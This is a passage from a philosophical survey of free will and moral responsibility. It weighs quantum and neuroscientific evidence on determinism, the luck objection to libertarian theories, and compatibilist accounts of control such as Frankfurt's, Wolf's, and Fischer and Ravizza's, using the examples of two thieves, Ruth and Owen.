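*Reframing the Free Will Debate* (Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025) argues that there is plenty of room for responsibility, and that philosophers should stop organising the subject around determinism. It begins with quantum mechanics. It interprets the uncertainty principle to mean that a particle never has an exact position and an exact momentum at once, which would mean there is no complete, exact state of the world from which the future could follow. The Schrödinger equation, which describes how a quantum system changes, gives only probabilities for what we will observe. In any single case, nothing earlier seems to fix which outcome occurs.

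A determinist can reply that hidden facts fix the outcome. Bell's theorem, a 1964 result supported by many experiments, doesn't rule out all such facts, though Potter and colleagues think it seems to. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (Allori and Bricmont, 2025) describes a theory by Louis de Broglie and David Bohm in which particles always have exact positions and move deterministically. If the particles start out distributed in a certain way, the theory makes the same predictions as textbook quantum mechanics. The velocity of one particle can depend on where all the others are at that moment, however distant. Bell's theorem doesn't exclude theories with this feature, and Bell himself did much to popularise this one.

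Superdeterminism also keeps determinism, by denying that experimenters' choices of what to measure are statistically independent of the particles they measure. Bell thought it would make the experimenters' free will an illusion. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) discusses the reply that superdeterminism is no worse for free will than any other deterministic theory, since compatibilists can accept it too.

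Potter and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on how one interprets quantum mechanics. An exact position would need infinitely many decimal places, but a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. So exact positions don't exist, and in a chaotic system the missing decimal places soon affect what happens. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, similarly argues that the exact paths of classical mechanics are only mathematical idealisations, though he traces the resulting indeterminism to quantum randomness.

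A state with finitely many digits can still have only one possible future. Palmer gives an example using a relative of the digit-shifting map. If you keep only 17 binary digits and add no new ones as they shift, the system always ends up as a row of zeros. An open future also requires assuming that new digits appear and that nothing determines them. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the limit on information, so determinism is still an open question.

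Many philosophers accept that quantum chance exists but think it averages out in anything as large as a brain. Potter and colleagues call the arguments for this view "Las Vegas arguments", because they are supposed to show that what happens in the quantum world stays there. Averaging explains why the temperature of a gas is steady although its molecules move erratically. But the argument is less convincing for a chaotic system, where small differences grow instead of cancelling out.

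However, Potter and colleagues reject the popular idea that one quantum event in one neuron tips a decision. They find little evidence that single quantum events generally sway neurons, or that one neuron firing once generally sways a mammal's decisions. They think indefiniteness is everywhere instead. A large molecule in a cell undergoes about 10¹⁴ collisions a second, and on their view the outcome of each is slightly indefinite. They think that, since many things could happen at any moment, philosophers should ask how a person makes what she wants happen, rather than where her freedom comes from.

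Palmer, by contrast, tries to keep determinism while denying that the Big Bang settled everything. In his model, information about the smallest scales enters "just in time", when it is needed to determine what happens at larger scales, rather than existing from the beginning. A person's past experience controls how much difference the new information makes. Suppose someone has thought repeatedly about a job offer and favoured accepting it 40 per cent of the time. When she has to answer, her brain sets a control parameter, α, to about 0.4. The new information then determines her answer, with a 40 per cent chance of a yes. If α were 0 or 1, the information would make no difference.

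The dilemma about determined and undetermined acts still applies here. If the late information was already part of the complete state of the world, the past settled the decision. If it was not, the earlier state and the laws did not fix the future, so the model isn't deterministic in the usual sense. Either way, the information was not up to the person deciding.

Palmer's test of responsibility is also odd. He suggests asking whether someone decided with an α well below 1, say below 0.9. This excuses a four-year-old who fires his father's gun out of curiosity. But it also seems to excuse an adult so set on murder that nothing could make him hesitate. Palmer assumes that a healthy adult who understood the consequences would not have such a high α, though some murderers presumably do.

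### Sensitive neurons

Whether chance in the brain affects decisions is partly a question for biology. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) studied how one extra spike from one neuron affects the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch. The extra spike produced about 28 more in the neurons that received it and detectably raised the local network's firing rate. The researchers calculated that this amplification would make a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts whatever the animal was sensing.

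The experiment shows that small disturbances can spread, but not that any of them are undetermined, since a deterministic network could amplify an extra spike too. It also gives a reason to doubt that one spike often changes what an animal does. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably encodes information mainly in firing rates, so the exact timing of a single spike matters little.

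*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from neurons in mice that were touching things with their whiskers. The neurons' responses varied less than a standard model of random firing predicts, and often as little as is theoretically possible. So some of the apparent noise in other experiments may be due to behaviour that the researchers did not control.

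In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues simulated a piece of rat cortex in which neurons release their chemical signals partly at random. This made the activity diverge chaotically, yet even weak input from outside the cortex could temporarily overcome the chaos and produce reliable spikes. The simulation assumed this randomness, so the result shows how chance would spread if it existed. Nobody has shown that an undetermined event in a brain made the difference between two decisions.

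### The readiness potential

In the most famous experiment about free will, conducted in the 1980s, the American physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to move a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it while they watched a pointer go round a clock. They then reported where the pointer had been when they became aware of their intention to move. Libet also measured the readiness potential, a slow electrical change in the brain that precedes voluntary movements. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, it began about 350 milliseconds before the conscious intention. Many people concluded that the brain decides before the person does, although Libet himself thought people could still consciously veto the movement.

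Even if that conclusion were right, it would have no bearing on whether determinism is true, because a process can be determined or undetermined whether or not it is conscious. *The performance of mind* also points out that Libet's participants had consciously decided to make the movement before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the movement's exact timing came late.

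In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation of the readiness potential. They supposed that a signal x builds up in the brain, and that a movement starts when x reaches a threshold. At each small step, x changes by

Δx = I − kx + noise

The constant I represents the general pressure to move at some point, because the participants have agreed to move. The term kx is a leak, which pulls x back more strongly as x rises. In the original model, the constant pressure brings x near the threshold but not over it, so the exact time of the movement depends on a random fluctuation.

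Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. If Schurger is right, they are selecting stretches of noise that happened to end at the threshold. The average of these stretches rises gradually, even though nobody had decided anything when the rise began. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports that, on this account, the decision comes only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they became aware of it. Schurger (2018) later refined the model in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* by using noise whose value at one moment resembles its value shortly before, as in real brains.

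Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, argue that many accounts of this work exaggerate the role of noise. Researchers have inferred the fluctuations from averages but never measured them directly. In 10,000 simulated trials, the constant pressure contributed an average of 0.7 units of input before the movement, and the noise contributed an average of zero. The noise explained only why some movements came sooner than others. Bogler and colleagues also show that a model with no noise during the trial can produce a similar readiness potential. In that model, chance sets the starting level of x and the speed at which it rises. x then rises in a straight line, so the time of the movement is settled as soon as the trial begins.

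In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) played a tone at random moments to students who were about to press a key. They asked the students to stop when they heard it and say whether they had already been preparing to move. After the researchers separated out the trials in which students could not stop in time, the readiness potential before the tone was unrelated to the answers. They think accumulating noise best explains this, and that people can sometimes notice how far the process has got when asked.

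Even if Schurger's model is correct, its "noise" is variation that the model does not explain, and it could come from deterministic processes elsewhere in the brain. Ruth's decision to steal was also not much like a decision about when to move a finger. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared decisions that mattered with decisions that didn't. They showed 18 people the names of two charities and had them choose one by pressing a key. In some trials the chosen charity would receive $1,000, while in others each charity would receive $500 whatever they pressed. When the choice mattered, people took more than twice as long and followed their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when it didn't.

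Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before meaningless choices but not before meaningful ones. The sample was small, and five of the 18 people showed a significant downward trend before meaningful choices, compared with 14 before meaningless ones. Still, the result makes it risky to draw conclusions about blameworthy decisions from Libet's experiment.

In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) compared free and forced choices of balloon colours in 49 adults. In both cases, brain signals other than the readiness potential built up to a fixed level before the response, and did so faster when people responded sooner. The readiness potential followed this pattern less reliably and looked more like a late stage in preparing the movement, so it may not be a sign of the decision.

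### The luck objection

Suppose libertarians are right that Ruth's decision was undetermined until she made it. Hume argued that she would then not be responsible. We blame a person, who continues to exist after the act is over. In his view, the act can count against her only if it came from something lasting in her character, such as greed. R. E. Hobart developed this idea in 1934, comparing an undetermined act to having your legs suddenly spring up and carry you somewhere you don't want to go. Hume and Hobart concluded that responsibility is compatible with determinism and even requires it.

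Their argument is convincing for acts that nothing in the person caused, but undetermined acts can have causes too. Ruth's greed may have caused the theft even though there was some chance she would resist it, and then we can learn something about her from the theft. Hobart could reply that, to the extent that her greed didn't determine whether she would steal, nothing in her did.

Van Inwagen's rollback story makes this reply vivid. Imagine that God returns the universe to exactly the state it was in a minute before Ruth decided, and lets it run again. Because her decision is undetermined, it may turn out differently. God does this many times, with these (invented) results:

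| Replays so far | Ruth takes the money | Ruth leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 73 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 698 | 302 |
| 10,000 | 7,004 | 2,996 |

The proportion of thefts is settling down at about 70 per cent. The argument then continues:

1. When the next replay begins, there is a 70 per cent chance that Ruth will steal and a 30 per cent chance that she won't.
2. Her character, reasons and thoughts at that point are the same as in every other replay.
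3. So nothing about her settles which outcome will occur, and it is a matter of chance.
4. If it is a matter of chance, it is not up to Ruth.
5. The original decision was no different from a replay, so it was not up to her either.

Alfred Mele makes the same point without frequencies, using two possible worlds that are identical until Ruth steals in one and not in the other.

Libertarians can object that line 3 assumes a decision must be settled before it is made. Perhaps Ruth settles it by deciding, and the table records 10,000 decisions, all of them hers. They can also say that the objector asks for the wrong kind of explanation. Ruth stole because she wanted the money. Nothing explains why she stole *rather than* left the money, given everything that had happened up to then, but we may not need such an explanation to blame her. The objector can answer that the problem is control, not explanation.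 If all Ruth's efforts and reasons are compatible with either outcome, it is hard to see what she contributes to one outcome in particular. Libertarian theories differ mainly in their answers to this problem.

One proposal is to place the chance before the decision. While Ruth deliberates, it might be undetermined whether she remembers that her employer is close to bankruptcy. The considerations that have occurred to her then determine what she decides, so her choice fits her reasons and isn't random. But on this view, what comes to mind isn't up to her, and once it has, she can't choose differently. The proposal therefore leaves the future open without giving Ruth any more control over it.

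### Torn decisions

Robert Kane placed the chance in the decision itself, but only in some decisions. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault and is torn between stopping to help and protecting her career. He thought that this conflict stirs up chaos in her brain, which amplifies microscopic chance and leaves her choice undetermined. Such choices help to form a person's character, and later acts may follow inevitably from that character and still be the person's responsibility. Kane hoped this would stop the regress in Strawson's Basic Argument, because the first responsible choices would not simply result from a character the person already had.

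To answer the luck objection, Kane compared such choices to efforts that might fail. Suppose a man swings his arm down on a glass table, and it is undetermined whether the glass will break. If it does, he can't excuse himself by saying that it was chance, because he was trying to break it and succeeded. Kane suggested that Ruth, if she is torn, is trying to make the honest choice and the selfish one at the same time, and each effort hinders the other. Whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts as her own.

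The comparison shows that chance doesn't always remove responsibility. But the man with the table made only one effort, and we blame him for making it. Ruth made both efforts in all 10,000 replays. If she is to blame for trying to steal, she seems equally to blame in the replays where she left the money. If she is to blame only when that effort wins, her blame depends on chance. Kane accepted that a choice like this is arbitrary in the sense that the person's earlier reasons don't settle it. He thought people take responsibility for it by choosing, a bit like a novelist deciding what a half-written character will do. This doesn't explain why Ruth deserves more blame than she would if determinism had settled which of the same two efforts won, though some readers will find it a good description of difficult choices.

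Kane also needs evidence that conflict between motives makes the brain sensitive to undetermined events. London and colleagues' extra spikes show that brain tissue can amplify small differences, but not that it does so more when someone is torn. It may also be a problem for Kane that people would have to try to make two choices they know are incompatible. People are often pulled in two directions, but someone can feel pulled towards stealing without trying to steal.

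Mark Balaguer, in a 2010 book, drops the double effort. He defines a torn decision as one in which a person's reasons for two or more options seem equally good, and she decides without resolving the conflict. Balaguer argues that if nothing earlier causes her to choose one option over the others, the choice is hers in the fullest sense, because she makes it consciously, on purpose and for reasons, and nothing else made her choose as she did. On his view, the right kind of indeterminism *increases* her control by removing anything else that might have determined her choice. Whether torn decisions are undetermined in this way is a question for neuroscience, and he thinks it is still open.

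This has the advantage of specifying what scientists would have to discover. The doubtful step is from "nothing else settled it" to "Ruth settled it". Perhaps nothing settles when a radioactive atom decays, but that doesn't mean the atom settles it. Balaguer can reply that an atom has no reasons and does not consciously choose. But Ruth's reasons supported both options equally, and she was just as conscious in the replays where she left the money. Her reasons and consciousness explain why either choice would have been hers, but not how she controlled which one she made.

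Torn decisions may also be rarer than the theory needs. Even when Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between two charities they had rated similarly, 83 per cent of the meaningful choices matched the earlier ratings. Many wrongdoers are not torn at all, so Balaguer would need another account of why they deserve blame, or would have to trace their blame to earlier choices, as Kane did.

### Agents as causes

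Other libertarians think these theories leave out Ruth herself, because they explain her decision by her desires, her efforts and some chance events in her neurons. They hold that a person can cause a decision directly, which is different from events inside her causing it. Chisholm held this view in 1964. When a man moves a stone with a stick, his hand moves the stick and an event in his brain moves his hand. Chisholm thought that the man himself causes the event in his brain, and that nothing causes him to do so.

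This offers a direct answer to the rollback argument. In some replays Ruth causes a decision to steal, and in others she causes a decision to leave the money. The replays differ in what she does, and causing a decision is controlling it, so it makes no sense to demand a further act by which she controls her causing. Van Inwagen is not persuaded, because Ruth is the same in every replay until she acts, yet she causes a decision to steal in about 70 per cent of them. Which decision she causes seems no less a matter of chance when we call her the cause.

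Defenders of agent causation therefore have to explain how an event that Ruth causes differs from one that merely happens in her. Chisholm recognised the problem and answered that causation between events is just as hard to explain. That is a fair reply to the charge that agent causation is unintelligible, but a weaker one to the question of why it should give people the control that ordinary causes lack. The timing of Ruth's decision is also puzzling. She existed for years before the theft, so her existence doesn't explain why she decided when she did. Randolph Clarke suggests that Ruth and her reasons cause the decision together. The reasons help to explain its timing and how likely it was, while Ruth settles what they leave open.

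Physics raises another difficulty for agent causation. If physical laws give a 70 per cent chance of the brain events involved in stealing, then over many similar cases people should choose to steal about 70 per cent of the time. A thought experiment quoted on the philosopher Philip Goff's website makes this point with duplicates of one person deciding whether to water a plant. If the decision were entirely up to each duplicate, the number who water it should vary unpredictably from one trial to the next. A reader there replies that an approximate frequency still leaves each duplicate room to choose. It does, but it would be a strange coincidence if countless independent choices always produced the frequencies that physics predicts without taking them into account. If the frequencies differ, agent causation conflicts with physical laws, and experiments could in principle detect the difference.

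Some recent theories try to give the agent a causal role without positing a special kind of cause. Potter and colleagues argue that microscopic laws leave many futures open, and that the organisation of a living thing can constrain which of them occurs. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues go further in *Only what exists can cause* (2022). They use integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain structure of causal power in the brain, to argue that the conscious person, and not her neurons, causes her willed actions. Their argument depends on this theory being right, including its claim about what really exists.

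*The Disutility of Indeterminism* makes a simpler objection to Potter and Mitchell's account, developed in a companion paper, that people gain control by constraining the chance in their brains and bodies. This may well be how living things act in a noisy world. But if control consists in limiting chance, it is unclear why Ruth would have less control in a world without chance.

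## Compatibilist accounts of the control that responsibility needs

If more chance doesn't give people more control, perhaps control depends on how a decision comes about, whether or not anything else could have happened. Many compatibilist theories since the 1970s take this approach. The best way to test them is to compare two thieves.

Owen works the morning shift in Ruth's shop, and he too has taken two hundred pounds from the till. He is a kleptomaniac. He has no use for the money, he is ashamed of stealing it, and he has resolved many times to stop, but when the urge comes he gives in. Most people would blame Ruth and at least partly excuse Owen. Determinism can't explain the difference, because if it is true, it applies to both thefts. So compatibilists have to say what kind of control Ruth has that Owen lacks.

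### Acting on a desire one wants to act on

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt answers that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take money. Frankfurt calls the first-order desire that actually moves someone to act that person's will. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will, which is more than wanting to have that desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand them better, without wanting the craving to make him take it.

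Frankfurt describes three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug, but he always acts on the craving instead. The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. Like an animal or a small child, he doesn't care which of his desires moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He can't abstain, so in Frankfurt's terms his will is not free. But he takes the drug "of his own free will" and may be responsible for taking it, because he has the will he wants.

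On this theory, a person acts of her own free will if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. Owen resembles the unwilling addict. Ruth meets the condition if she is content to be moved by her wish for money. She needn't have thought about it, since Frankfurt allows that a person's will can match her higher-order desires without effort. He also thinks that a person could have the will she wants even if determinism is true.

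However, Owen's wish to be honest is just another of his desires, and it is unclear why it should represent him any better than the urge to steal does. If it needs support from a third-order desire, that desire will need support too. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires, which leaves no further question to ask. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) called this arbitrary. If a commitment can end the series, the higher-order desires are unnecessary, since people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

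Frankfurt revised the theory twice. In 1987 he required that nothing oppose the higher-order desire and that the person think further deliberation would not change it. But an addict who has wearily given up the struggle could meet both conditions. He later added that the person's commitment must be active and wholehearted. As the philosopher Scanlon observes, Frankfurt was by then asking the same question about a person's higher-order attitudes that he had first asked about ordinary desires.

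The theory also ignores where desires come from. If the drug itself causes the willing addict to approve of his craving, he is still responsible on this theory. Frankfurt was willing to accept such consequences, as his verdict on the devilish neurologist's victim shows. He thought that an addict and the person who deliberately made him one can both be fully responsible, just as two strangers who flick two switches for the same light at the same moment are each fully responsible for its going on. This comparison shows that we can blame the victim without blaming the manipulator less, but it gives no reason to blame the victim.

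### Desires and values

Watson replaced the orders of desire with a distinction between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. Watson uses "valuational system" for the considerations that lead to a person's judgments about what is best, all things considered, and "motivational system" for the considerations that move her to act. She acts freely when her values guide what she does.

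Owen's urges operate independently of his values, so his thefts are unfree. Watson points out that such urges might arise at random, so what makes them compulsive doesn't depend on determinism. Ruth, by contrast, judged that the money was worth the risk and acted on that judgment. Her values also seem to represent her better than a higher-order desire does. She can reject any one of them by appealing to others, but if she rejected them all, she would have no point of view from which to judge anything. But David Velleman asks why judgments about value should have this authority, and his question applies to any theory that identifies the real person with one part of the mind.

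If Ruth instead concludes that she ought to leave the money but takes it anyway, her desire has defeated her values, just as Owen's did, and on Watson's account her theft is unfree. Yet few people would excuse a thief because she had decided that stealing was wrong. Watson admits in a footnote that his distinction does not separate weakness of will from compulsion. In his introduction to a 1982 anthology that reprints both papers, he also admits that the problem of brainwashing affects his account as much as Frankfurt's. His paper does answer the objection that determinism would make everyone like a kleptomaniac, which was his only aim. He did not mean it as a defence of compatibilism.

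### Being able to see what is right

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, raised a different problem with the story of JoJo, whose father, a brutal dictator, brings him up to share his values. JoJo becomes just as brutal. He wants to be moved by his cruel desires, and he acts on what he values, so he passes both Frankfurt's test and Watson's. Wolf denies that he is responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong, and so he isn't sane in her sense of the word. She argues that people who seem to want a responsible person to have created herself need only ask that she be sane. Ruth didn't choose her original character, but she can recognise what is wrong with it and try to correct it.

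In a later book, Wolf argues that responsibility requires the ability to recognise what is true and good and to act accordingly. Ruth has this ability. Owen can see that he shouldn't steal but can't act on it, and JoJo can't even see what is wrong. Wolf treats praise and blame differently. Someone so honest that she could not keep a lost wallet still deserves credit for returning it, since being able to act badly would not make her any freer. But it would be unreasonable to blame someone who could not have done the right thing.

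Wolf's account therefore requires that Ruth could have done otherwise. Wolf argues that even if physics determined the theft, it doesn't follow that Ruth's psychology did, and that only psychological determinism would remove the ability. This resembles Christian List's claim that people have options at the level of agents. *No Easy Compatibilism* argues that List's theory and two other recent ones tacitly give up either the fixed past or the fixed laws, without explaining why this is better than giving one up openly, as earlier compatibilists did. Wolf's view seems to give one up tacitly too.

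Her verdict on JoJo is also less obvious than she supposed, since Faraci and Shoemaker report in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* that ordinary people's judgments about the case don't support it. Her theory implies that someone can become so corrupt that he no longer deserves blame, which will make many readers uneasy. But it would be hard to justify blaming a person for ignoring reasons he was never able to understand.

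### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process that led to a person's act was sensitive to reasons, rather than which part of her represents her. They call the control that responsibility requires *guidance control*, and a person has it if her act comes from her own moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is whatever process in her produced the act, such as ordinary deliberation.

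Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to act on the reasons one has recognised. It is difficult to decide how much of each to require. If the mechanism that produces an action had to respond to every sufficient reason, nobody could be responsible for knowingly doing wrong, because anyone who does so fails to act on a sufficient reason they have recognised. If responding to any one reason were enough, a madman who steals money would be responsible even if he would have left it alone only if the notes had odd serial numbers.

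Fischer and Ravizza therefore require more receptivity than reactivity. Keep the mechanism the same and imagine situations in which there is sufficient reason to act differently. The mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if:

1. the person would recognise an understandable pattern of such reasons, including some moral ones; and
2. in at least one of these situations, she would act differently because of the reason she recognised.

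The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the demand for a pattern with the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz but would stop for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, something is wrong with how she weighs reasons. She may also keep dancing after hearing that her mother is injured, even while admitting she ought to go. This failure does not make her less responsible, provided that her deliberation responds sensibly to enough other reasons.

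Ruth easily meets both conditions. She knew what her employer would lose, and she would have closed the till if she had noticed a camera. JoJo, as Wolf describes him, fails the first. Owen recognises all the reasons that Ruth does, so if this theory excuses him, it must be because he fails the second.

Fischer and Ravizza assess whether the mechanism behind an action, rather than the person, responds to reasons, because they accept Frankfurt's argument about the idle device in Ruth's brain. With the device in place, Ruth would steal even if she noticed a camera, so she does not respond to reasons. But the theft came from her ordinary deliberation, which would have responded to the camera if the device were absent.

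A mechanism can pass this test in a deterministic world, because the test involves different reasons, and so a different past. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that what actually moved Ruth was sensitive to reasons, not that she could have left the money. They also conclude that responsibility requires no further control.

This only works if we can tell when a mechanism in an imaginary situation is the same as the actual one, and Fischer and Ravizza rely on intuition for that. Ishtiyaque Haji proposes keeping fixed the desire that immediately led to the act, everything that gave the desire its strength, and the person's values. Carolina Sartorio thinks we don't need mechanisms, because the actual causes of an act include the absence of certain reasons. Ruth stole partly because there was no camera, and we can see from this how her act depended on reasons without asking what the same mechanism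 would have done in other situations.

### Whether reacting to one reason is enough

The second condition requires a reaction in only one imaginary situation. Fischer and Ravizza defend this by claiming that a mechanism which reacts to one sufficient reason could react to any reason the person recognises. They need this claim because Ruth did not react to the reason she actually had and, if determinism is true, would not have done so in exactly the same circumstances. Michael McKenna and Paul Russell have pointed out the irony that we blame Ruth for ignoring her employer's loss when our evidence that she had control is that she would have reacted to something else, such as a camera. Only the claim about reactivity connects that evidence to the reason she ignored.

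Suppose Owen would not steal from the till if a police officer were standing next to him. He recognises an understandable pattern of reasons, including moral ones, and would act on one of them in some situation. He therefore meets both conditions, and under the theory he is as responsible as Ruth. But his response to the police officer seems to show only that he can resist when he is frightened enough, not that he could have resisted for his employer's sake.

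Fischer and Ravizza discuss the similar case of Brown, who is addicted to a very pleasant drug called Plezu. Brown would refuse the drug only if an especially strong reason gave him much more energy or focus than usual. They reply that a different mechanism would then be operating, so his refusal would not be evidence about the actual one. They could say the same about Owen and the police officer.

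McKenna objects that nothing supports this description except the wish to save the theory. It would be at least as natural to say that Brown has a single mechanism that reacts only to strong reasons. The reply is also risky, because if a strong reason can switch on a new mechanism in Owen, an incompatibilist may suggest that the camera would have done the same in Ruth.

The claim therefore looks false, but the theory can do without it. Fischer and Ravizza could require a person to react to a reasonable range of reasons, including some moral ones. Ruth would meet this requirement if she would also have closed the till on remembering that her employer was close to bankruptcy. Owen would not meet it if nothing short of a police officer would stop him. There would be no sharp line between the two, and a selfish thief who responds only to the risk of getting caught would be a hard case. The lack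 of a sharp line may be an advantage, since most people think compulsion can partly excuse someone. But the change gives no reason to think Ruth could have reacted to the very consideration she ignored, so a compatibilist has to argue separately that a general capacity to react to such considerations is enough.

### Making the mechanism one's own

Someone could implant a reasons-responsive mechanism in another person's brain, so Fischer and Ravizza add that the mechanism must be the person's own. She makes it her own by *taking responsibility* for it, usually while growing up. This involves seeing that her choices affect the world and accepting that others may fairly resent or thank her for them. She must also have formed these beliefs in an appropriate way, not through brainwashing or trickery.

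Alfred Mele's story of Beth and Ann shows why a person's history might matter to responsibility. One night, without Beth's knowledge, brainwashers replace her values with those of a very different woman, Ann. The next day the two act alike and for the same reasons, but Beth seems less free. Fischer and Ravizza can explain this, because Beth has never taken responsibility for the mechanism that now produces her actions. On their account, responsibility depends partly on how a person came to be as she is, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it.

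A manipulator causes greater difficulty if he arranges someone's whole childhood so that she takes responsibility for her mechanism in just the way he planned. Pereboom says he can add such details to the manipulation stories about Professor Plum. Fischer has answered that Plum would then be morally responsible, but that the manipulation would keep him from being blameworthy. This avoids the unpleasant verdict that Plum is to blame, but it implies that blame requires something more than guidance control. Incompatibilists will ask whether Ruth has this further thing in a deterministic world.

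The condition also seems to excuse some people too easily. A bully who sincerely believes that nobody has the right to resent him has not taken responsibility for what he does, but people blame him partly for that refusal. Mele's own proposal avoids this problem by requiring only that a person did not acquire values she cannot shed through a process that bypassed her ability to assess them. This excuses Beth but not the bully. It also doesn't excuse Ernie, whom a goddess designed as a zygote, because he had no such ability to bypass. A compatibilist who adopts this proposal has to accept that Ernie may be responsible.

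### Control as competence

Daniel Dennett thought that much of the fear of determinism comes from confusing causation with control. In his 1984 book *Elbow Room*, he proposed that A controls B if A can bring B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. The pilot of a radio-controlled plane controls it in this sense, by watching what it does and correcting its course. The state of the universe before there were people may have caused Ruth's theft, but it never controlled her, because it wants nothing and can't correct anyone's course.

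Dennett focuses on how well a person can control herself, which we can judge only by varying the circumstances. Two deterministic chess programs can differ greatly in skill, and the difference shows over many games even if each program could make only one move in any exact position. Likewise, Ruth can put off a decision, estimate risks and resist most temptations. Owen may do all this equally well in the rest of his life, but he loses self-control at the till. Competence comes in degrees, so Dennett does not need to claim that someone who reacts to one reason could react to any.

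Competence alone doesn't make someone a proper target of blame, since chess programs have it too. Dennett adds that a responsible person must understand moral reasons and be able to respond to criticism. He argues that a society has good reason to hold such people to its rules. Ruth deserves blame roughly as a player who commits a foul deserves a penalty, because she understood the rules and was able to keep them. This is a reasonable account of why people should keep practices of blame, but it doesn't defend basic desert, as Dennett acknowledged when he rejected retributivism in a 2018 exchange with the sceptic Gregg Caruso. They therefore disagreed partly about whether desert that depends on the benefits of a practice should be called desert.

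### Actions without conscious deliberation

*Indirect compatibilism*, an article by Andrew Latham, cites evidence from neuroscience that conscious processes do not directly cause most of our actions, which is a problem for any theory that requires them to. Latham proposes that an action can be indirectly free if its cause is an unconscious process that conscious ones have influenced. If a cashier had deliberately got into the habit of pocketing change, and one evening did it without thinking, she could still be responsible.

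The theory needs to limit which kinds of influence count. Owen has spent years consciously fighting his urge, and this has surely affected the urge, perhaps for the worse. If any influence at all were enough, his thefts would be indirectly free. A natural remedy is to require that the influence help people do what they have reason to do, which brings back something like reasons-responsiveness.

Latham (2026), in *Indirect Freedom*, combines this with the claim that the ordinary concept of free will is conditional. On his view, free will requires the undetermined powers that libertarians describe if people actually have them, but not if nobody does. This would explain why most participants in the experiments by Nadelhoffer and colleagues denied that people in an imaginary deterministic world had free will. If the participants assumed that their own choices were undetermined, they would have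 applied the stricter standard. On Latham's view, they could learn that determinism is true and correctly conclude that they had been free all along.

The proposal makes one person's freedom depend on facts about other people. An exact copy of Ruth in a deterministic world would be free if people here lack libertarian powers, but not if they have them. We are used to this kind of dependence with words like "water", since whether a liquid on another planet counts as water depends on what is in our rivers. But it would be odd if whether someone deserves to suffer depended on how other people's brains work.

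These disputes show that compatibilists agree on little beyond their name. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Many Faces of Compatibilism* (Kuźniar and Rabinowicz, 2025) opened an issue of the journal *Theoria* on the subject. At the University of Warsaw conference *The Many Faces of Compatibilism* (2024), Rabinowicz spoke about two intuitions behind free will, one about alternative possibilities and one about endorsement. The willing addict fits only the second, since he endorses what he does but has no alternative.

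### Whether control is enough for desert

A responsibility sceptic can accept nearly everything in these theories. Ruth responds to reasons and Owen, at the till, largely doesn't, and that difference matters for deciding whom to argue with and whom to treat. But the sceptic objects that compatibilists describe Ruth's abilities in ever finer detail without justifying the further claim that she deserves to suffer for what she did, even if her suffering does no good.

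R. Jay Wallace offers the most promising answer, which starts from fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argues that ordinary excuses and exemptions rest on two principles. The first is that people don't deserve blame for breaking an obligation unless they broke it. The second is that it is unreasonable to make moral demands on people who lack the capacity to understand or meet them. Someone who fails to phone for an ambulance because he has broken his leg has an excuse under the first principle, since his injury, rather than a lack of concern, kept him from the phone. JoJo, if he is as Wolf describes him, is exempt under the second, and so is Owen, at least when it comes to stealing. Determinism would not show that nobody breaks obligations or that everybody lacks these capacities, so these principles give no reason to excuse Ruth.

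Sceptics can reply that it may also be unfair to make people suffer for what ultimately came from factors beyond their control. Wallace's account makes this principle somewhat harder to defend, because sceptics can't support it just by pointing to the excuses people already accept. They have to rely on cases like Plum's, and people's reactions to those cases have more than one explanation.

Wallace's principles still concern when blame is *unfair*, and showing that blame is not unfair does not show that it is deserved. A compatibilist can try to show desert by starting with guilt, which is milder than punishment. If Ruth came to understand what she had done to her employer, she would feel guilty, which is painful. Feeling this pain seems to do her no injustice, since it is part of taking the wrong seriously. This is a plausible case for a small amount of basic desert, though it comes nowhere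 near justifying prison. A sceptic may still say that the value lies in Ruth's understanding, and that nobody would have any reason to wish the pain on her if she could understand the wrong just as well, and put it right, without it.

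## Responsibility as part of how people treat one another

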